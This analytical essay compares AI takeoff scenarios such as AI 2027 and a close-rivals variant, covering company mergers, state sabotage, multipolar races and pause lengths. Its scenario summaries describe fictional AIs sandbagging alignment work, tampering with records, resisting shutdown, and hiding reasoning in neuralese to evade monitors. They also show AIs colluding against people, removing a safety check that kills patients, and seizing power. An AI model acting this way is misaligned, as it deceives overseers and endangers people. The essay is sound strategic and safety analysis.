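Rules against theft and distillation only keep a follower from catching up. Governments in the scenarios also change the lead directly by merging companies, deciding which company gets the chips, and attacking projects abroad.

### Merging companies

In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary decides in mid-2026 to nationalize AI research. The companies only share ideas at first, but by the end of the year they also share model weights and divide work among their data centers. Within about a year, the best researchers all belong to a group led by DeepCent. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go to a site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group starts with almost half of the country's AI computing power and has about three-quarters by August 2027.

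None of this shortens DeepCent's lag, which in Dean's security supplement is still about six months in early 2027, when China steals Agent-2. Without pooling, the lag might have grown, because OpenBrain already had better AI to help with its research. Pooling also protects the project from the cyberattacks that the American President orders in retaliation for the theft. They do no serious damage because 40 percent of China's AI computing power is by then at the Tianwan site, cut off from outside networks.

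In reality, China showed little sign of such a merger in 2026. DeepSeek released its own flagship model in April, and Moonshot released one in July. Companies could share ideas without outsiders knowing, but they would have little reason to train competing models if they had pooled their chips. The Chinese state has been more active in hardware, and *AI 2027* cites the $47.5 billion chipmaking fund it set up in 2024. Without a merger, DeepCent would have only part of the country's chips and would be a weaker competitor than it is in the story.

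The American merger comes later. The White House draws it up as a contingency plan in August 2027, and in the slowdown ending the President carries it out in November, after OpenBrain has spent a month replacing Agent-4 with a safer but weaker model. He uses the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Under the Act, a president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defense and can control who gets essential materials, services and facilities.

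*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues that a president might use these powers to tie up so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a leading model. The companies would remain private, at least formally.

In the *AI 2027* story, five trailing American companies close their AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times China's 10 percent. The United States has 70 percent, but the rest is in small clusters, in critical uses or otherwise too hard to gather. The companies' leaders agree to the deal beforehand, giving up lawsuits and accepting token payments in return for a say in running the merged company. If they refused, *AI 2027* predicts, the result would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

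The merger adds surprisingly little to OpenBrain's lead. In December its AI is about as capable as DeepCent's. In February its progress multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. OpenBrain was at about 70 in January, so it probably passed DeepCent's level only a week or two before it reached 200. In Cotra's simple model of research, a project with a fifth of the chips works at a fifth of the pace once AIs do the research. DeepCent would then fall behind by 0.8 months every month and be about seven weeks behind by February. The scenario doesn't explain why the lead is smaller than that. OpenBrain may need time to bring the new data centers up to its security standards, or its safer training methods may be slowing it down.

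### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the Act against a real AI company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give the military unrestricted access to its AI by that Friday, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). If the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs. Fortune (2026) described the supply chain label as reserved for firms from adversary countries, such as Huawei.

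Amodei refused, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a California judge called this "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. About four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work, Huamani (2026) wrote in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic was considering further review.

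The Pentagon dispute supports the assumption in *AI 2027* that a merger needs the companies' consent, because seven months after the dispute began, two courts had reached opposite results on closely related questions, and the scenario's whole takeoff lasts nine months. The cases differ in that the Pentagon wanted to change how a model behaves, while the President in the scenario wants chips.

A lawsuit might not stop a forced merger, though. The Pentagon was already removing Claude while the appeals case was pending, and a president could likewise take the chips before the courts ruled. He would still need the companies' engineers to keep the data centers running, which is another reason to buy their cooperation.

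The label didn't visibly push Anthropic out of the leading group. In November the company released the model that set a record on the Epoch index. It had lost a customer but kept its computing power, which the scenarios suggest matters much more.

### Giving the chips to a different company

In the AI Futures Project's scenario with close rivals, the President uses the same law to take away OpenBrain's chips. Before that, in October 2027, OpenBrain's two American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, merge voluntarily under the Elaris name. Later that month, the government has two AIs, Elaris's Elara-3 and OpenBrain's Agent-4, test each other for hidden goals, and the results lead to Agent-4's shutdown.

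With the United States now behind China, the President wants to combine the American companies' computing power. He could merge either OpenBrain or Elaris into the other. He chooses to build on Elaris because Elara-3 looks more and more trustworthy, while OpenBrain's older Agent-3 may have the same problem as Agent-4. In early November he has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris.

OpenBrain loses its lead because of government intervention rather than a faster competitor. The United States is behind China for only about a month, but that depends on having another American company close enough to replace OpenBrain. If the next American company were nine months behind, as *AI 2027* allows, giving it the chips would mean continuing with a much older AI while DeepCent was close to Agent-4's level.

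The President could also have picked the wrong company. Agent-4 had tampered with its own records before the tests, and human scientists found the results ambiguous. Steven admits that he has Elaris succeed at alignment partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of all the leading companies together. In part IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", he predicted that a government AGI project would be running by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He expected an intelligence explosion to follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

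He didn't think this required the government to own the companies. The government might work with them as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through a joint venture that the labs join more or less voluntarily. The merger in *AI 2027* takes a similar form.

Aschenbrenner gives no figure for the lead such a project would have, but he thinks the US would have hardly any lead without one. He argues that private companies couldn't keep China from stealing their AI, and that competition could push them all to rush. A single project could use every available chip and protect its secrets with help from American intelligence agencies. It could also delay a training run for three months without being overtaken by another American company.

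The effect of intervention on the lead depends heavily on when the government acts. Aschenbrenner wants it to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, because security takes time and China may already have the models if Washington waits. But his historical examples of government action vary widely in speed. In early 2020, Congress went from largely ignoring COVID to spending more than 10 percent of GDP on it within weeks. The atomic bomb project was much slower to start. Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi initially got $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began only in December 1941. A delay that long would be more than twice the length of the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

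In late 2026 the US government was still leaving AI companies in charge. On September 29 President Trump and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The terms aren't legally binding, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making them binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

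The accord does not pool chips or choose a leader. If the audits take time, they should slow all the signers by a similar amount, which would keep their order the same but slightly reduce the United States' lead over China. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since he allowed until 2028. For now, American policy looks more like February 2027 in *AI 2027*, when the President's advisers warn him that nationalizing OpenBrain would destroy what makes it valuable, and he adds some security requirements to its contract instead.

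### Slowing the rival with cyberattacks

A government can also widen the lead by holding the follower back. For the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, Dean estimates how much each side's sabotage slows the other's research.

| Date | DeepCent's loss | OpenBrain's loss |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 40% | 5% |

These numbers are rough, and a footnote in the same document implies that OpenBrain lost 10 percent in August, not 3. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's loss is 25 percent in December and reaches 40 percent only in February 2028, because OpenBrain has temporarily given up its technical lead. The losses include those caused by precautions, such as DeepCent having to check its training data many times in case the Americans have tampered with it.

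In Dean's forecast, sabotage has little effect for most of 2027 because he assumes that an attacker needs much better AI than the defender. He asked 10 people at a security workshop how much better America's hacking AI would have to be than China's for America to gain an extra month of lead within three months. They said it would have to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long. OpenBrain's advantage is only fourfold in August but 50-fold in December. This estimate is important to the plot, but ten guesses about a kind of conflict that nobody has experienced are thin evidence for it.

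The effect on the lead also depends on how many chips the follower has. The table shows how much DeepCent's lag would grow each month if it would otherwise work at two-thirds or one-fifth of OpenBrain's pace at the same stage. One-fifth is its pace in Cotra's model after the American merger.

| DeepCent's loss to sabotage | Two-thirds of OpenBrain's pace | One-fifth of OpenBrain's pace |
|---|---|---|
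| None | 0.33 months | 0.80 months |
| 10% | 0.40 months | 0.82 months |
| 25% | 0.50 months | 0.85 months |
| 40% | 0.60 months | 0.88 months |

A 40 percent loss nearly doubles the rate at which a well-equipped follower falls behind. After the merger, the same loss makes little difference because DeepCent is already falling behind by most of a month every month.

If attackers had gained the upper hand earlier, the United States might have been able to slow DeepCent by 40 percent from February 2027 rather than from December. At two-thirds of OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent would have fallen almost three months further behind by the end of the year. OpenBrain would then have had time for a longer pause to investigate Agent-4.

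China would gain just as much from effective sabotage. To stop its lag from growing, DeepCent would have to slow OpenBrain by a third, far more than the 5 percent in Dean's forecast. But it could also target a few critical training runs. Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train, so ruining three runs in a row would delay OpenBrain by around nine weeks, as much as its whole lead. Dean tentatively expects defenders on both sides to gain the advantage in 2028, which would make a lead safer when it is most valuable.

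### Would a rival tolerate a large lead?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no country will be able to keep a large lead. A country that builds superintelligence threatens all the others, they say, because it may dictate terms to them if it can control the AI, and the AI may kill everyone if it can't. They expect other states to try to stop the project and probably succeed, because a giant data center is much easier to damage than to protect.

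"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the threat of sabotage between states with rival AI projects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even if it is attacked first. A state would begin with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting training data. It could then openly attack cooling systems or power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Putting a data center underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and bribed insiders could still sabotage it.

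Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore oppose a national project like the one Aschenbrenner describes. They argue that satellites could easily spot a desert compound full of AI chips, and that China wouldn't wait for the project to succeed. By their reasoning, a government that combines its companies' AI efforts to widen the lead makes an attack more likely.

One difficulty is that Hendrycks and colleagues don't define a large lead. In September 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is only two months ahead, but those two months contain 59 months of human-speed research, and the company is making a year of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a lead could become intolerable to the other side before it had decided what to do. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and to use the threat of one to demand inspections. They also suggest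 having AIs inspect data centers and report only whether anyone there is building a dangerous new model, though they call this speculative.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that threats of sabotage may be the default, but considers them stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can disrupt it. In *AI 2027*, China can't see much after it loses its last spy in August, shortly before OpenBrain finishes Agent-4.

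Better security could also remove the milder options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI makes projects very hard to hack or sabotage, only missiles will be left as a threat, and the standoff will become dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes agreements not to fortify data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. Such agreements wouldn't do much to keep projects open to hacking, because a company has to keep spies away from its model weights, and many of the same precautions keep saboteurs out. The security that Aschenbrenner recommends to preserve the American lead would therefore weaken deterrence that relies on the threat of sabotage.

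It is also unclear whether a state would risk war with a nuclear power over a data center. Hendrycks and his coauthors think missile strikes are probably unnecessary but recommend building data centers far from cities in case they happen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists three precedents for sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied attacks on Germany's during the Second World War, and American hacking of North Korea's. The targets were much weaker countries or a wartime enemy. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but didn't act, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

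The history gives more support to covert sabotage than to open attacks on a major power. Covert sabotage could well slow a leader down, but the strategy Hendrycks and his coauthors propose depends on it stopping one. In *AI 2027*, the stronger side inflicts a 40 percent loss on DeepCent, the weaker side, and still leaves it with a multiplier of 150.

*AI 2027* treats war as a serious risk but never has China start one. In August 2027, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centers. In the slowdown ending, China considers going to war that December if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Two months later, OpenBrain's AI warns the President that China might attack if America tries to dominate it. He tries anyway, and the two countries make a deal before any fighting starts.

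The scenario of close rivals comes nearer to MAIM. On December 4, 2027, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates. Iran says it acted in self-defense to slow the American intelligence explosion, and Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States, which has only just regained a narrow lead, agrees to negotiate. However, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner have been stirring up the conflict, so the governments aren't simply deterring one another. In his comments on the scenario, Kokotajlo thinks the upheaval and the treaty that follows come "a bit too fast" and are a bit too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. He can also imagine the United States racing on and winning, or a third world war.

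## What changes when several projects stay close

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors have little effect on the plot. In the AI Futures Project's scenario of close rivals, two of them begin 2027 only a month behind. Elaris Labs sells a very reliable personal assistant, NeuroMorph has the best coding model, and OpenBrain has the best automated researcher. Steven, who wrote the scenario, thinks a race this close would have three main effects. Companies would be more afraid to slow down, they would release powerful AI earlier to raise money, and the world would have a greater variety of powerful AIs.

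He expects the racing to make a catastrophe more likely and the early releases to make one less likely. He isn't sure what effect the variety would have, because more companies make it more likely that someone builds a safe AI, but also that someone builds a dangerous one.

### Racing

The usual objection to having several leaders is that they will neglect safety. A company whose rival is a month behind has a strong reason to spend its chips on making its AI more capable rather than on checking the AI's goals. In the story, the three companies accept security staff from the White House, but they care most about staying ahead of one another.

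In early 2027 OpenBrain speeds up its AI by letting it think in neuralese, long lists of numbers that people can't read, instead of in words. NeuroMorph quickly does the same. Elaris tries neuralese too, finds that it makes cheating harder to catch, and goes back to readable text to protect its reputation for reliability. By summer Elaris has lost ground to its rivals because of this choice, despite its advantage in computing power.

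As OpenBrain pulls ahead, Elaris and NeuroMorph start private merger talks. They complete the merger in October, after a whistleblower leaks an OpenBrain memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40 percent of the new company, and Elaris's Elara-3 becomes its only flagship model. In November the President makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to the new company. The three-way American race lasts only about ten months, after which the country again has one leading project.

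Steven admits that he gave racing little weight in the plot. OpenBrain already devotes only 3 percent of its computing power to alignment in *AI 2027*, so he saw little left for a closer race to cut. By August in his own story, OpenBrain is still at 3 percent, but Elaris is at 7 percent, and NeuroMorph has gone from 4 to 9 percent after a fatal accident. The three average about twice OpenBrain's share. No event in the plot accounts for Elaris's higher share. Elaris is simply a more careful company, and a race between three companies like OpenBrain would look much worse.

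His reason also covers only one kind of caution. A company can delay a release or switch off a model it doesn't trust, and a close race can discourage both, no matter how little computing power goes to alignment. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee takes OpenBrain's best AI out of use while DeepCent is two months behind. In Steven's version, OpenBrain carries on despite rumors that Agent-3 is only pretending to share its makers' goals. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 after the leak causes a public outcry, and shuts it down when the President orders it to. The race seems to matter more in the story than Steven's comment suggests.

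### Earlier release

In May and June of the story, company boards argue about whether to sell their newest agents. Some executives want more time to fix the models and would rather use the chips for research. Others answer that the first company to sell will attract the customers and investors who pay for new data centers. Those who want to sell win the argument. The new agents can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers, and unemployment rises sharply.

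A hospital network then has NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 update the software that dispenses medication. To make the system faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that is rarely triggered. Some patients get extra doses, and four people in intensive care die. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that Neuro-2 knew about the risk and didn't tell the engineers. Its training had rewarded speed and never included the conditions that led to the overdoses.

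Protests follow in several states. NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and Congress passes a long-debated bill requiring AI companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for national security testing. Congress also provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph's safety team finds that the company's models seemed to cheat less partly because they had become better at hiding it. Steven argues that these events prepare the public and the government to take the leaked memo about Agent-4 seriously in October.

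The releases come only slightly earlier than in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain starts selling a weaker version of Agent-3 in July. Most of the difference comes from the accident, which alerts the public to the danger. A single dominant company could have had such an accident too, but a close race makes one more likely, since the executives who wanted more time to fix the models lost the argument and the companies took a risk with public safety.

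Four deaths also seem unlikely to have such an effect. A reader of the scenario replied that people would forget the story within days, and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to change politics that much. Even then, the reader expected a poor policy response. The reader may be too pessimistic, since the hospital deaths in the story come after months of anger about lost jobs. Other scenarios also differ on what an accident would achieve. In CFG's "Diplomacy" scenario, an AI copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, and governments respond by jointly funding safety research. In its "Take-off" scenario, terrorists use an AI to make a virus that kills several travelers. Governments tighten controls on laboratories, but AI companies keep releasing more powerful models.

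### A greater variety of AIs

Simple arithmetic shows why variety could help or hurt. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 30 percent chance of building an aligned AI, independent of how the others do.

| Outcome | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI is aligned | 30% | 3% |
| Some are aligned and some aren't | – | 63% |
| No AI is aligned | 70% | 34% |

Going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 30 to 66 percent, but lowers the chance of no misaligned AI from 30 to 3 percent. Three companies are therefore safer only if an aligned AI can usually contain a misaligned one.

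Real AI companies hire from each other and use similar methods, so they may all make the same mistake. In one scenario, the fictional companies OpenBrain and NeuroMorph both adopt neuralese early, and both end up with misaligned models. The more alike companies are, the less a second or third one raises the chance that at least one avoids the mistake.

Elaris succeeds partly because it does something different. By keeping its AI's reasoning readable, it gets an AI, Elara-2, that is honest about its own behavior, so its developers notice when the AI's goals start to drift. It also gets help from a competitor. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research on the inner workings of AI to train Elara-3, which thinks in neuralese without the earlier bad behavior. (Another reader wanted the scenario to name real companies, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have behaved differently and the outcome may depend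 on which is ahead.)

The government benefits from this variety in late October, when it has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other. The Department of Energy runs isolated copies of both, so that they can't conspire with other copies of themselves, and gives each the other's memories and records. In a week they carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has tampered with its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts can conclude only that Agent-4 is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

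A one-month lag may already be too long for a rival's AI to evaluate the leader's. In *AI 2027*, at its pace between August and September, OpenBrain does more than three years of human-speed research in a month, and Elaris has been falling further behind all summer. Elaris's AI, Elara-3, is therefore evaluating a much more capable system. It is more useful as a replacement for Agent-4 after the President has Agent-4 shut down.

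A misaligned AI also has more possible allies when there are more AIs. After China steals Agent-4, DeepCent's own AI, Deep-1, secretly joins forces with it. The two AIs run hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout DeepCent's research, so that each depends on the other. Gatlen doubted that AIs could make a similar deal in *AI 2027*, because the weaker one couldn't tell whether the stronger one was deceiving it. That objection is good when one AI is far ahead but weaker when the two are nearly equal, so AIs from a close race might find it easier to cooperate against people.

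Steven lists advantages on both sides of a conflict between aligned and misaligned AIs. An aligned AI can tell the truth when people question it, and if they believe it, they will give it their support and their chips. A misaligned AI can act without anyone's permission and use weapons that are easier to build than to defend against. In the story, American computing power lets Elara-3 overtake the other two AIs, which Steven thinks would have taken over the world if it had needed more time to catch up. A single aligned AI is therefore enough to prevent a takeover in his scenario, but only because its side has the most chips.

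### Two changes at once

Steven's scenario also has Agent-4 resist being shut down, so a proper comparison would need four scenarios, and these are only two of them.

| | Agent-4 accepts shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| American rivals 3 to 9 months behind | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Missing |
| Two American rivals 1 month behind | Missing | Steven's scenario |

The plot suggests how the missing stories might go. The second theft by China, the spread of Agent-4's weights around the world, and the threats of war that follow all depend on Agent-4's resistance, while the hospital accident, the merger of Elaris and NeuroMorph, and the tests don't. If Agent-4 had accepted its shutdown in a close race, the United States could have switched to Elara-3 and probably stayed ahead of China. If it had resisted when OpenBrain had no close American rival, DeepCent would have had Agent-4's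 help while the Americans fell back on Agent-3, which may have been misaligned too. On this reading, close rivals helped a great deal, and the scenario ends badly for other reasons.

Steven's account of the benefits has a similar problem. He says that early releases alerted society, which led to the forced merger, after which 20 percent of the computing power went to alignment and control. But the President merges the companies because the United States has fallen behind China after the theft and shutdown of Agent-4. The early releases may have made the merger politically easier, but they didn't create the emergency that prompted it.

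Among Steven's smaller changes, easier alignment and a more competent government improve the outcome whatever the size of the lead, while more persuasive AIs mostly help Agent-4. The alignment assumption is especially important because the close race only helps if Elara-3 is trustworthy. If Elaris had failed like the others, the President would have had no safe AI to build on.

Kokotajlo found the plot too fast and somewhat too optimistic, but he agreed with Steven about the resistance. He said the slowdown ending in *AI 2027* is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and he thinks it would realistically find some way to fight back. If he is right, the best comparison for Steven's story is a version of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 fights back against a company with no close American rival. That version would probably end worse than the published slowdown ending.

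### CFG's grid

CFG varies the number of leaders more systematically. It sorts its five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and by whether development is centralized, with one dominant actor, or decentralized, with several competing ones. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of the scenarios, describes these placements as approximate. Four of the endings below come from the "Plateau" and "Take-off" scenarios, in which AI spreads most widely. The last comes from "Arms race", in which governments control the leading projects.

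| Ending | How the others keep up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A bright winter | The leader's largest training run yields only modest gains | Cheap, useful AI spreads widely, and people have time to adapt |
| Decentralized mayhem | A competitor matches the leader's breakthrough in four months and releases its model's weights | Hackers remove the safeguards and launch waves of attacks |
| The cognitive revolution | A Chinese company stays a few months behind with efficient methods and state help | AIs run a rich and mostly peaceful world |
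| Loss of control | The same as in the cognitive revolution | Misaligned AIs seize power and build a joint successor |
| Multipolar world | China steals American models, then slips somewhat behind again | A nuclear standoff leads to a shaky truce among three blocs |

Progress is gradual in the first two endings, and followers catch up mainly because the leader struggles to extend its lead. In "Decentralized mayhem", competitors also hire the leader's researchers and learn how it made its breakthrough. A four-month gap would be large during a takeoff, but here it only postpones the release of a dangerous model.

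"Take-off" assumes, more boldly, that followers keep up even while AI speeds up research. The Chinese company, UnboundAI, makes up for a shortage of chips with better methods. China's president then arranges an alliance with a domestic technology giant, which gives UnboundAI five times as much computing power. In late 2027 the American leader, FrontierAI, releases an open model, and two days later UnboundAI responds with one that is better at software engineering. But FrontierAI's open model is five months behind its in-house models. A year later the gap between the companies' flagship releases is two months, though FrontierAI had been using its model internally for some time before releasing it. Outsiders would therefore think the race was closer than it was.

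The Centre for Future Generations says in its account of the method that it changed an ending of "Take-off" after DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open models. That was a sensible change. By late 2026 most estimates put Chinese labs four to nine months behind, which fits "Take-off" better than "Big AI", where a chip shortage leaves them more than a year behind by early 2027.

The two endings of "Take-off" show that the number of leading projects does little by itself to determine the outcome. Both have many superintelligent AIs from several companies. In the better one, most of these AIs continue to act in people's interest, although they compete with rogue AIs for computing power. In the other, most were never aligned, and their goals conflict. They negotiate in secret for months instead of keeping each other in check, then build a single successor, Descendent, that pursues a compromise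 among their goals. Because a few of them still care about people, Descendent leaves humanity an area about the size of North America.

"Big AI" shows that a close race can also produce concentrated power. Three American companies are nearly level in the lead, with two more just behind, yet CFG describes the result as control by a few dominant firms. In one ending, people suspect the five of quietly dividing the world market to keep newcomers out. The five companies focus on making money and keeping users rather than on more powerful AI. Companies with equally good models can make very different choices about whether to race, and a grid with only two axes leaves this out.

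The number of disasters among the Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) endings also doesn't show how often decentralized development goes wrong. CFG gave no likelihoods, and it left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought policymakers would learn more from the dangerous cases, not because it considered the others unlikely.

### Is it safer to have several leaders?

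*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, argues that people worry too much about having many powerful AI projects and too little about having one. The institute funds research on decentralized AI, so it has a stake in the argument. The post accepts that in a multipolar world, where several actors hold power, many people might be able to make biological weapons, any project might try to take over, and competition could push everyone into choices that leave them all worse off.

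A single project has problems that a competitor might help correct. Whoever controls it could impose their values permanently, so ruthless people would have a strong incentive to seek control of it. It would also probably do less testing than a whole industry, so a deceptive AI would have fewer people to fool. Steven's story supports the point about testing. NeuroMorph discovers its AI's hidden cheating after a customer's accident, and OpenBrain's model gets an outside examiner only because Elaris exists.

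The post adds that rivals might attack a single project before it succeeds, which agrees with the argument for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But having three American companies wouldn't necessarily reassure China. If the companies are a month apart, China faces three projects that could soon give the United States the same power. A multipolar world would have to include China to remove that reason for an attack.

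Some of the proposed remedies would also take time to build, and in a nine-month takeoff few of them would exist before the race was over. The post suggests personal AIs that find and negotiate deals for their owners, and AIs that read each other's code to check whether they will keep their word. Both might make it easier for rivals to agree not to race. But the post calls its list of ideas a starting point, and it notes that smaller actors have a better chance of catching up if AGI takes longer to arrive.

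A commenter on the post reasoned, much as above, that having more leading AIs makes both a well-aligned one and a badly aligned one more likely, but still mostly favored having several, for two reasons. If two superintelligent AIs were in conflict, people too weak to defeat either could still decide which one won. A debate between AIs would also be more convincing if different companies had built them, because they would be less likely to collude. Agent-4 and Deep-1 are a counterexample, although their designs were related, since Deep-1 started as a stolen copy of Agent-2, an earlier model in Agent-4's family.

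The number of AIs also matters. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity could probably survive a handful of superintelligences under human control, run by a few governments. With many more, a single reckless owner could do enormous damage if attack is easier than defense. In Steven's scenario, the three American companies cause an accident that kills four people, but the threat to everyone comes after Agent-4 publishes its weights and more than a dozen countries, along with criminals and terrorists, start using it.

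A close race makes that kind of spread more likely because a model could escape from more places. In Steven's story, China has spies in all three American companies. If each company had a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss would be 27 percent. With one project, the chance would be 10 percent, and the government could concentrate its best security staff there.

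## How much caution a lead can pay for, and what a treaty changes

A leader that pauses to check whether its AI is safe uses up its lead, because the follower keeps working. To draw level, the follower has to repeat what the leader did in the months that separate them:

*longest pause = lead ÷ follower's relative speed*

A follower's relative speed is its current pace divided by the leader's pace at the same stage. DeepCent's relative speed is about two-thirds, so OpenBrain, with a two-month lead, can pause for about three months before DeepCent catches up.

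| Lead | Example | Longest pause if the follower is equally fast | At two-thirds of the pace | At half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Scenario of close rivals | 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| 2 months | *AI 2027* | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | Average Chinese lag, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months | 10.5 months | 14 months |
| 24 months | Top of Anthropic's range for 2028 | 24 months | 36 months | 48 months |

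More chips don't let the leader sustain a full pause for longer, because the follower is catching up with work the leader has already done. They can only speed up the safety work or help the leader widen its lead afterward.

Theft can end a pause early. If the follower steals the leader's best model during a pause, the lead is gone as soon as the follower gets the model running, because the leader hasn't improved its own copy since the theft.

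The leader may also misjudge how far ahead it is. If Anthropic had relied on its public scores and started a four-month pause in November 2026, OpenAI would have caught up in the second week.

A leader with more chips than its rival can also be cautious without stopping. In Cotra's simple model, once AIs do the research, a project's pace is proportional to the chips it uses. OpenBrain could therefore move a third of its computing power to safety and still keep up with DeepCent, but it devotes only 3 percent to alignment.

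### The committee's vote

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team has two main reasons to distrust Agent-4 by September 2027. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover when they are irrelevant to its work. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent AI, even if the new one is weaker.

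In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. They think a slowdown would lose the lead unless the United States attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

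In AI 2027, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes. The evidence and the two-month lead are the same in both endings, so AI 2027 evidently doesn't treat a lead of that size as settling the question. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears tip the vote.

If the committee votes to race, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than people. By November OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent has grown to three months, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain refused to stop in October because its lead was too small, but its leaders now treat the larger lead as a reason to continue. They ask the President, "Why stop when we are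 winning?" and he agrees with them.

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, so half a million of them have to send each other messages in English. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 saved on different dates about the same research. Because the copies can't agree on a story, they contradict one another. The experts discover that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read an AI's mind and has hidden this so that it can make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down.

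In November OpenBrain has a replacement for Agent-4 called Safer-1, which it built from Agent-2's early training and which thinks in English. Safer-1 multiplies research speed by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so each month OpenBrain does 50 fewer months of human-speed research than it would have with Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts, so it can't plot much without being noticed.

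Hundreds of alignment researchers then use it to test new training methods. They read the thoughts of each AI they train, see which goals it has picked up, and change the method. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

### Could OpenBrain afford to slow down?

The slowdown therefore sets OpenBrain back three months, the longest delay its lead allows. At two-thirds of OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent would reach OpenBrain's October level in January, just as OpenBrain returns to it. In the story, the two are about equal a little earlier, in December.

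By then OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, because American companies were forced to merge in November. In February its newest AI, Safer-3, multiplies research speed by 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's AI, and OpenBrain is ahead again.

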